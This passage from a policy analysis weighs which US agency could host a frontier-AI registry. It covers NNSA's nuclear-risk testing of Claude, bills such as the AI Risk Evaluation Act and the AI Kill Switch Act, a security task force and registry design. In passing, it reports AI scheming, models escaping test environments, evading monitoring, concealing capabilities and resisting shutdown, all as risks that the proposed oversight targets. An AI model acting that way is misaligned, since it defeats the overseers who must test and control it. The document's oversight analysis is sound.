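NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its specialists tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published the results.

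After a year of this, Anthropic and NNSA began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear technology into harmless and worrying ones. NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, because it could not show NNSA its users' conversations and NNSA could not show it secrets. NNSA then checked that the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

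The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that flags nearly 4% of harmless conversations would still have a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. The perfect score on harmless prompts is therefore weaker evidence of a low error rate than it seems. In real conversations, the classifier flagged some harmless discussions of news from the Middle East, which a second review cleared. It also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

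This work is good evidence that the department can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use. It is weaker evidence that the department can check a company independently, because Anthropic generated the prompts, ran the classifier and reported the results. NNSA's own tests of Claude would be better evidence if the results were public.

Much of the department's other AI testing serves the power industry. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* describes Mjölnir, a platform at Lawrence Livermore where utilities and their suppliers can upload a model, attack it and compare it with others. Sandia is developing tests of AI in simulated energy infrastructure. Both should help a utility decide whether to trust a model with part of the grid, but a frontier registry would need different tests.

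The department mostly works on frontier models through CAISI. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) announced that the laboratories would lend experts to the centre, partly to develop classified tests for chemical and biological risks. Ten of the laboratories also joined a taskforce on AI and national security that the centre chairs. CAISI's 2026 agreements with developers allow taskforce members to take part in evaluations, including in classified settings. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

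CAISI can also get help elsewhere. It worked with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI, to produce a set of 600 chemistry questions, and Scale has already used them to evaluate about 30 frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not name the Energy Department. It assigned the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, in consultation with NIST and others. The department's laboratories may still have a part, because the White House had not published the resulting testing framework when CBS News covered it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

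### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would give the department a much larger job. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, introduced on 29 September 2025, would require the Energy Secretary to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment.

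The bill covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the model is for use in interstate or foreign commerce. It applies as soon as a developer takes steps to start the training run. It has no revenue test, so a start-up with no revenue would have to take part in this programme, though it could stay out of the FRONTIER Act's registry. The bill also covers open-source models, unlike H.R. 8094, the FTC bill. But the bill does not specify whether later training counts towards the threshold, and a developer that kept a model entirely to itself might argue that the model was not for use in commerce.

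| Provision | What the bill requires | Registration or more? |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Every covered developer takes part in the programme | Close to registration, but without a form or a list |
| Information | Details of training and architecture, when the Secretary asks | Registration |
| Access | Code, training data and model weights, when the Secretary asks | More |
| Testing | The department offers standardised and classified tests | More |
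| Bar on deployment | No release, sale or outside access unless the developer has complied | Registration, with a strong sanction |
| Penalty | At least $1 million for each day of violation | Registration, with an unusually high fine |
| Oversight plan | The Secretary recommends a permanent system to Congress within 360 days | More |

The tests would cover loss of control, use of a model as a weapon by adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming", which the bill defines as an AI system deceiving the people who design or operate it. Expert teams would attack each model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers are likely to. Outside assessors would also examine the models where feasible. The department would give participants a formal report on the results and develop plans for containing dangerous systems.

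Beyond testing, the bill would require the department to propose ways for the government to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. These could include nationalisation. The 360-day plan would have to suggest any new office, agency or extra funding that permanent oversight might need, so the department could recommend another host for the registry. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

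#### Would it be licensing?

The bill contains no pass mark or approval step, so a developer that handed over everything, took part in the tests and received an alarming report could still release its model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* therefore overstates the scheme's strictness by calling it "pre-market approvals".

In practice the Secretary might still be able to hold up a release. A developer must provide whatever materials the programme needs, and one that had not yet answered a request would arguably be out of compliance and unable to deploy. The bill doesn't limit how many requests the Secretary may make or how long testing may take. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a commentary on the bill, similarly criticises the programme as "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would grow into active regulation.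 Congress could reduce the uncertainty by setting a deadline for tests and stating whether a bad result can block a release.

The bill goes further than a registry in most respects, but it doesn't require companies to report that they are training a frontier model. Developers would supply information on request, so the department would first have to find out who they were. Requiring developers to notify the Secretary before training would solve this.

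The start date also needs work, because the bar on deployment appears to apply as soon as the bill becomes law, up to 90 days before the programme exists. A court would probably not fine a company for failing to join a programme that didn't exist, but the drafters could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence.

#### Prospects and a narrower version

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which had taken no action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That committee oversees the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that in September the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was discussing a different plan with other senators. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Those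 talks suggest that the Energy Department is not the Senate negotiators' first choice.

Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs propose a smaller role for the department. Their ATOMIC Act would have it test advanced models only for nuclear risks, according to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. This role fits the department's expertise far better than the one in the Senate bill, which would also have it assess threats to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets, subjects on which nuclear physicists have no special knowledge.

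### Running the registry from the laboratories

The department could probably make good decisions about who must file, because people who run supercomputers already have to measure large computing jobs, which is close to what a threshold on training compute requires. The Senate bill makes little use of this knowledge, however. The Secretary could propose a new definition of a covered model, but it would take effect only after a joint resolution of Congress approving it became law. If Congress acted slowly, the threshold could become badly out of date as training becomes more efficient.

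Of the registry's duties, protecting filings suits the department best. It has long experience with classified work, and the classifier project is a useful example of deciding how much of a secret an outsider may see. The Senate bill still needs a confidentiality clause, because it would let the department collect model weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have a working copy of the model, so they are a far more valuable target than the forms that McKernon and colleagues designed.

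Keeping model weights at a weapons laboratory has its own risks. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* points out that the laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks but do much of their other computing in less restricted spaces. A foreign spy who broke in to steal a company's model might also pick up information related to nuclear weapons. American officials might also mistake commercial theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and respond much more forcefully. Putting the registry on an isolated system would reduce these risks, as would testing models on the developer's premises and never storing the weights at the laboratory.

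The department is also better prepared than NIST or the FTC to check filings. Its scientists can test a model's knowledge of weapons, and its computing staff could read the logs of a training run. But NNSA spent a year testing one company's models for one kind of weapon before it started on the classifier. The Senate bill would require the department to cover several companies and many more risks, and to report its first lessons to Congress within 360 days, without new funding.

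Enforcement is a weak point. The department has long required makers of refrigerators and other appliances to certify each model's energy use, and it can fine those that break the rules, so it has experience keeping a register of products. But an AI model, unlike a refrigerator, can be retrained after it is tested. The department also has little experience policing software companies, and the Senate bill would not give it subpoena power or the right to inspect premises. The bill also does not specify who would impose the fine.

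Only developers of models above the threshold have to answer the Secretary's requests. The imaginary developer that reports 9.6 × 10^25 operations could exploit this by insisting that it was below the threshold, and the department would have no clear right to see the logs that might disprove the claim. A company that admitted it was covered would have a strong reason to comply, since a full year's violation would cost at least $365 million, a hundred times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for operating without a current statement.

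The department's record on passing information to others is promising. Anthropic planned to share the classifier approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers could build their own. The Senate bill does less for urgent warnings because it doesn't require developers to report incidents. Daniel Ho, of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told lawmakers that testing before release is not enough and that they should add reporting of harmful events. Under the bill, a developer whose model escaped its controls could wait to report it until the Secretary asked.

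### Partner and overseer

The main objection to the department is that it builds AI with the companies it would oversee. Trump launched its largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The programme aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, AI systems and scientific data. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, previously worked at IBM for 22 years, according to POWER's *The Genesis Mission*.

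In October 2026 eleven companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total is about eight times the $293 million that the department offered research teams in the mission's main funding call, although donated software and credits are hard to value. FedScoop also reported that large teams had to include a private partner to apply, and that the first 278 awards included more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations.

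Companies may expect revenue in return for their contributions. In *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, praised the arrangement and described an investment and an opportunity cost, "and then the revenue will flow." Consortium members also run its working groups, one of which deals with developing and validating AI models. A developer could therefore help shape how the department validates models while the department is testing that developer's own product.

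The laboratories are also customers of the AI companies. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado for national security research. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The order followed a dispute over how the Pentagon could use the company's AI. Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the department then began reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and uses. An unrelated dispute can evidently disrupt voluntary testing. A statute would help by requiring both the company and the department to continue the tests.

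The conflict would become acute if the department's scientists found that an OpenAI model gave real help with a weapon while other teams in the department were using that model for Genesis projects. The Secretary would have to decide how hard to press a partner whose withdrawal would set back the department's best-known programme. Congress once broke up the Atomic Energy Commission over a similar conflict, since the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

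The department's supporters reasonably reply that it can find out what a model does without taking the developer's word for it. With the weights on its own computers, its scientists could test the model on secret questions that the developer could not prepare for. Secrecy matters because models learn from widely distributed tests, as Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop. The scientists also know things about weapons that no developer could teach them.

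This reply is convincing about measurement, but correct results are useful only if someone acts on them, and the scientists would report to a Secretary who also answers for Genesis. Congress could require the scientists to send their findings directly to its committees, and could put the programme under an official with no part in Genesis. NNSA would otherwise be the natural place for it, but NNSA has its own Genesis assignment, which *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) describes as classified AI development.

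## What changes if the registry is treated as a national security matter?

The Energy Department's main attractions, its cleared staff and secure buildings, matter more if Congress mainly wants the registry to protect against hostile governments and terrorists, because secrecy is then more important. A registry meant to inform customers and the public should be mostly open. A focus on security also makes two more agencies plausible hosts. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and utilities resist hackers.

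### Why the registry would be a target

A foreign spy who gained access to a detailed registry would learn in one place which American models are the most capable, where the computers that train them are, how companies guard the weights, and which safeguards testers have broken. Today a spy would have to break into five to ten companies to learn all this.

The government already treats AI models as targets for theft. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register, makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. A year earlier, four House members from both parties proposed that the NSA write a security playbook for defending advanced AI, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. Anyone trying to steal a model would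 also want any registry file that describes how its developer protects it.

Supporters of a security host conclude that it needs three things:

- Staff with clearances, because some test results would reveal how to build a weapon. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace government reviews partly because they lack clearances, MeriTalk reports.
- Secure systems, because a single break-in could expose every developer.
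- Links to intelligence agencies, which may learn that a foreign group is after a particular company and could warn it.

This argument is convincing for only part of the registry, because developers' names and models' release dates are already public and require no clearance. Security agencies also lose secrets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the NSA, and within weeks one of them was used in the WannaCry attack, which hit hospitals and companies around the world. A secure host would reduce the risk of theft, but it would still be wise to collect as little dangerous detail as possible.

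### What secrecy would cost

If the whole registry were secret, customers could not check it, and McKernon and colleagues' design would lose its main means of enforcement.

Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. When a developer publishes its test methods, a university researcher can point out that the questions were too easy. Few outsiders could do this with a classified test. Many researchers at American universities are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get US security clearances.

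The government needs help from civilian testers. In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that companies and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, evaded monitoring or taken other unexpected actions. In their letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for more testing capacity at CAISI and the national laboratories, and for testing by qualified outsiders. Rounds sees a large role for civilian testers even though he works mainly on defence, as chair of the Senate subcommittee on military cybersecurity.

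Another drawback of secrecy is the power it gives the White House. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) objected to a reported plan to give the NSA and the White House cyber office first access to new models. He argued that an administration able to delay a release could demand concessions unrelated to safety, such as changes to a model's political answers. His example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Officials later withheld approval until a model's ideology satisfied them, which turned registration into licensing.

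Officials have much less room to abuse their power if a filing takes effect as soon as the agency receives it, because they have nothing to approve. Civilian officials could abuse an approval power too, but the secrecy of a security agency makes abuse harder to challenge. A company that loses a dispute over a classified test may be unable to explain publicly why the decision was wrong. The order to stop using Anthropic's technology, which followed the company's dispute with the Pentagon, suggests that the worry about abuse is realistic.

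### Three designs from 2026

Each of the three designs below gives a security agency a central role, and none creates a public list of models.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is covered | NSA director, after a classified test of hacking ability | Homeland Security, by yearly rule | Commerce, in coordination with the Pentagon, NSA and others |
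| What the government receives | Early access to models, if developers agree | Incident reports within 15 days | Access to models, and details of training, tests and release plans |
| Main recipient | Treasury, NSA and CISA design the system together | Homeland Security, through CISA | NSA |
| Power to stop a model | None | After an incident | Before release |

#### The June 2026 order

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies, and can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners.

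Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including classified benchmarks run by the NSA and a review period before release. The order also requires suitable protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and against insiders who might misuse or leak what they see. A later Congress could make participation compulsory without designing a new system.

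Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This clause doesn't mention registration, so a duty to file a form without waiting for approval would not obviously conflict with it. But the order doesn't create such a duty, and the authority for one would have to come from Congress or an existing statute.

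The NSA's test would be a poor way to decide who files in a general registry, because it measures only cyber capabilities. A model could be weak at hacking and still give dangerous help with a pathogen. A classified threshold would also be awkward in a compulsory scheme, since a developer might not know how close its model was to meeting it. The order lets officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate", which is reasonable for volunteers but too vague for companies that face fines.

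The order does more to help pass on warnings. It creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators cooperate to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The agency holding the registry could use the same contacts to warn a bank or water company that a new model can exploit its software, but it would need another channel to warn rival developers about a dangerous model behaviour.

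#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran on 23 July 2026, would require covered companies to be able to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. Homeland Security would run the scheme through CISA's director.

A company is covered if it makes a system available to others, the system meets a $100 million test for computing power, and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A company that built a successful product on someone else's frontier model could therefore be covered, which would be useful if only that company could cut off the product's users.

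The computing test prices the power used to develop a system at current US cloud rates. Take the imaginary developer whose main training run used 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the usual threshold. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, achieves 40% of that and rents for $2 an hour:

- 9.6 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.4 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 67 million chip-hours
- 67 million × $2 = about $133 million

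The developer would be over the limit, but if chip rent fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost $67 million and fall below it. A dollar threshold therefore lets larger training runs stay under the limit as chips get cheaper. Homeland Security could correct this because the bill requires it to update the definitions every year. The first update is due within 90 days of enactment, which looks optimistic given how long BIS took over its 2024 proposal.

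Companies would report four kinds of incident within 15 days of learning of them:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

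None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, so the bill might not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, Broadband Breakfast suggests. The timing may explain the gap, since the sponsors' text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The Homeland Security Secretary could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text requires a covered incident to have already occurred. That makes the power narrower than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which applies to an imminent risk, although three of the four kinds of covered incident need not have hurt anyone, which makes it wider in that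 respect. A 15-day reporting deadline also fits badly with an emergency power, since the damage could be done before the Secretary heard about the incident.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. The Secretary would also have to report each order to Congress. These steps would limit executive discretion, though the Secretary who issued the order would also decide whether to reconsider it.

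Homeland Security would have very strong enforcement powers. It could subpoena documents and testimony, which the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could not do. After notice and a hearing, it could also itself impose penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the lower rate, a year-long violation could cost up to $730 million, 200 times the FRONTIER Act's penalty for operating without a current statement.

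CISA also has far more money than CAISI. MeriTalk reports that Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for it in fiscal 2027, including over $60 million to hire for critical positions. But most of its work is network defence, and it would need other specialists to judge why a model had concealed something.

The bill would exempt companies' nonpublic submissions from federal and state public records laws. This would protect incident reports better than the FRONTIER Act would, but the bill provides for no public summary to offset the secrecy. Because it also has no registration form, Homeland Security would have to work out which companies were covered, and it might learn little about a developer that had no incidents.

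#### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

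A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, so the arrangement is close to licensing. The main safeguard against indefinite delay is that the developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

The workload could be heavy. If ten developers each submitted four models or major updates a year, the NSA would conduct 40 reviews a year. If each review took 30 days, three or four would be under way at any time, and if each took 60 days, six or seven would be. The NSA could probably judge a model's hacking ability quickly, but it would need to borrow biologists and chemists.

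Under the bill, the NSA would receive information that belongs in a frontier registry, including details of unreleased models. But the Commerce Department would set the rules, which suggests that even supporters of a security review want a civilian department to decide who must submit to it.

Some equally sensitive information could go to a civilian department. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*.

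The House also sent the two security bills to different committees. The Kill Switch Act went to Homeland Security, and the American AI Security Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence.

### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a Washington Post report that intelligence agencies had sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

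The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The members commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

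The task force coordinates agencies and appears to have no legal powers of its own. No statute lets it fine a company or demand records. Its leaders still warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. The warning was somewhat credible because members can use their own agencies' powers. In the same week, Ferguson's FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic its demands for documents on safety incidents.

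The Justice Department set up its own task force to organise AI investigations and serve as its contact with Clayton's White House group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This gives the White House group a way to reach prosecutors, but prosecutors can bring a case only if a company has broken a law. Failing to report an incident to the task force does not by itself break one.

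Michael's assignment comes closest to a registry. Stan reports that Michael is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The system could help officials respond quickly to warnings from companies that cooperate, but it would not be a complete record of frontier models, and a later President could abandon it.

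The task force also oversees the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. At a meeting on 3 December, six companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the companies meet those dates, a future registry could collect the auditors' findings. But the accord cannot replace a duty to register, because companies that never signed it have not agreed to any of this.

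### Could a two-part register satisfy both sides?

A registry could have a public list and a protected file. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by publishing a list of companies but not incident reports or the full versions of redacted documents. The accident plans that chemical plants file with the Environmental Protection Agency are a precedent. In 1999, Congress restricted access to the plans' worst-case scenarios for fear that terrorists would use them to choose targets. The public can still read the scenarios in federal reading rooms, a few plants at a time.

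For frontier models, the fields could divide like this:

| Field | Public list | Protected file |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal and trading names, registration status | Emergency contacts |
| Released model | Name, version, release date, main uses, whether still on the market | Dangerous uses found during development |
| Unreleased model | Nothing by name; a yearly total for the industry | Name, purpose, who uses it internally |
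| Training compute | Whether it exceeds the threshold | The figure, the calculation and supporting logs |
| Model design and data | Openness, licence terms, broad types of data | Parameters, token count, architecture |
| Hardware | Nothing | Location, speed and owner of the clusters |
| Security | Whether an assessor has checked it, and against which standard | Measures protecting the weights |
| Evaluations | Risks tested, who tested them and when | Methods, full results, safeguards that failed |
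| Incidents | Type, date and whether the developer has fixed the cause | Technical account, affected systems |

The public list would let a hospital check a product and let a journalist see that a developer had never tested for biological risks. A thief would learn little from it that companies don't already publish. Model weights and working instructions for defeating a safeguard should stay out of both parts of the registry. They could remain with the developer, where inspectors could examine them, so that a break-in at the registry would not expose them.

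Test results are the hardest field to classify as public or secret. Publishing that a model had failed a biological weapons test would warn buyers to avoid it, but it would also tell terrorists which model to look for. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the agency could wait until the developer fixed the problem and then publish a summary. If anyone can download the model's weights, users could keep the dangerous version even after a fix, so the agency might have to withhold the result indefinitely.

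The public would also learn little about unreleased models. It would see only a total across all companies, even though a company's most capable model may be one it uses internally. Publishing a total for each company would reveal more, but rivals could use those totals to guess at release plans. Public scrutiny would therefore remain weakest for some of the models that matter most, and cleared auditors or congressional staff would have to provide oversight instead.

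Officials would also be tempted to move fields into the protected file, because a leak is more likely to end their careers than unnecessary secrecy is. CAISI stopped publishing its research, which shows how easily an agency can become less open when no law requires it to publish. Congress could list the public fields in the statute and let the agency withhold one only if it sends congressional committees a written reason and reviews that reason after a year.

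Only a small part of the protected file, such as detailed results from weapons tests, would need a classified system. Ordinary confidentiality rules, like those that cover industry surveys under the Defense Production Act, would suit parameter counts and training logs, so civilian engineers could work on most of the file without clearances.

Because there are so few developers, a handful of cleared employees could probably manage the classified part of the registry. A civilian agency could therefore hold the whole registry if it had a secure room and access to intelligence warnings. The need for secrecy is a good reason to give security agencies some access to the registry, but a much weaker reason to have one of them hold it.

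## Would a new agency do better?

Congress could also create a civilian agency to hold the registry. A new agency would have no chip licences to process, no research partners to please and no open cases against the companies that file. But it would start with no staff, and since June 2026 Congress has been able to give agencies very little independence from the President.

### Four proposals

The best-known call for a new AI agency came in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports that he told Senator John Kennedy he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the licence away and enforces safety standards. Pillsbury names four senators who supported a new AI agency at that hearing: the Democrats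 Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, and the Republican Lindsey Graham. Registration was incidental to Altman's answer, although an agency would need some record of the models it licensed.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on 8 September 2023 (Inside Privacy, 2023). The text from the Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal would require developers to register with "an independent oversight body" if they built sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Registration is more prominent here than in the other three proposals, but it is still a step towards a licence. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The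 body could audit applicants.

The Center for AI Policy, a research and advocacy group, supported the framework. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that the licensing body should examine who can access a model's components and whether the model can write malware, design biological weapons, copy itself or deceive people strategically. One agency would therefore need expertise in several fields that is now spread across government departments.

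The Center for AI Policy published its own bill, *Model Legislation*, in April 2024. It combines permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, emergency powers and a dedicated government office. Registration is incidental in this bill too, since a developer would enter the government's records by applying for a permit. But hardware monitoring could help officials find developers that had not applied, which is difficult under most registry designs.

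Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act framework, released on 1 October 2026, goes furthest. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) argues that AI harms can spread too fast for officials to stop them afterwards, and that fines neither repair the damage nor deter companies. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* reports that Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, praised the plan and argued that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before they do business.

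*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a framework for a new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, that would oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Chartered companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. The article notes that the framework does not define "AI company". The Authority might therefore have to charter thousands of small firms that a frontier registry would not cover.

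Congress would decide the most important cases. The Authority would approve only companies worth less than $1 billion, and a company that can afford frontier training is probably worth more. Charters would need renewal every ten years. If Congress had to pass an ordinary bill for each renewal, 41 senators could block a frontier developer's, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. The process would produce a list of chartered companies only as a by-product.

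None of the four proposals would create an agency mainly to keep a registry. Their supporters want an agency that can refuse permission, which takes far more staff and legal authority than collecting registration forms. Their arguments therefore support a new licensing agency more strongly than a new agency to hold a registry.

### What counts as a new agency?

A "new agency" can be any of three kinds of body:

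| | Bureau in a department | Single-headed agency | Multi-member commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An official who answers to a cabinet secretary | One head, who answers to the President | Several members, who vote |
| Example | BIS | The Environmental Protection Agency | The FTC |
| Lawyers, personnel office and computer systems | Can share the department's | Mostly needs its own | Mostly needs its own |
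| Speed of decisions | Fast, if the secretary agrees | Fast | Slower |
| What a change of President does | Usually brings a new secretary and new priorities | Usually brings a new head | Used to change the majority gradually; now the President can replace members at once |

The proposed Office of AI Security would be a bureau in the Commerce Department. Blumenthal and Hawley call their proposed body "independent," which suggests one of the other two forms. Jayapal's plan could take any of the three forms, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury.

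New York's RAISE Act creates an AI oversight office inside an existing agency, the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

Commissions used to have a major advantage because Congress could give their members removal protection, meaning the President could dismiss them only for causes stated in law. For FTC commissioners, the causes were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A commissioner could vote to investigate a company the President liked without being fired for it.

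### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and cited none of the three causes for removal. Slaughter sued. The law seemed to favour her, because in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for FTC commissioners.

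The Court ruled against her by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned as follows:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one President, who needs subordinates to carry out the laws.
2. The President is responsible for those subordinates, so he must be able to dismiss them at will.
3. The FTC exercises executive power because it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court.
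4. Congress therefore cannot protect its commissioners from dismissal.

Roberts overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for one narrow point about bodies with no executive power. He also described executive power broadly, saying that an agency exercises it whenever it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. A registry host that set thresholds by regulation or fined developers would almost certainly be exercising executive power, however many members ran it. The Court had already rejected protection from removal for the head of a single-headed agency in *Seila Law* (2020), which concerned the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

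The ruling leaves four possible openings for removal protection:

- A body that exercises no executive power need not follow the rule. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions.
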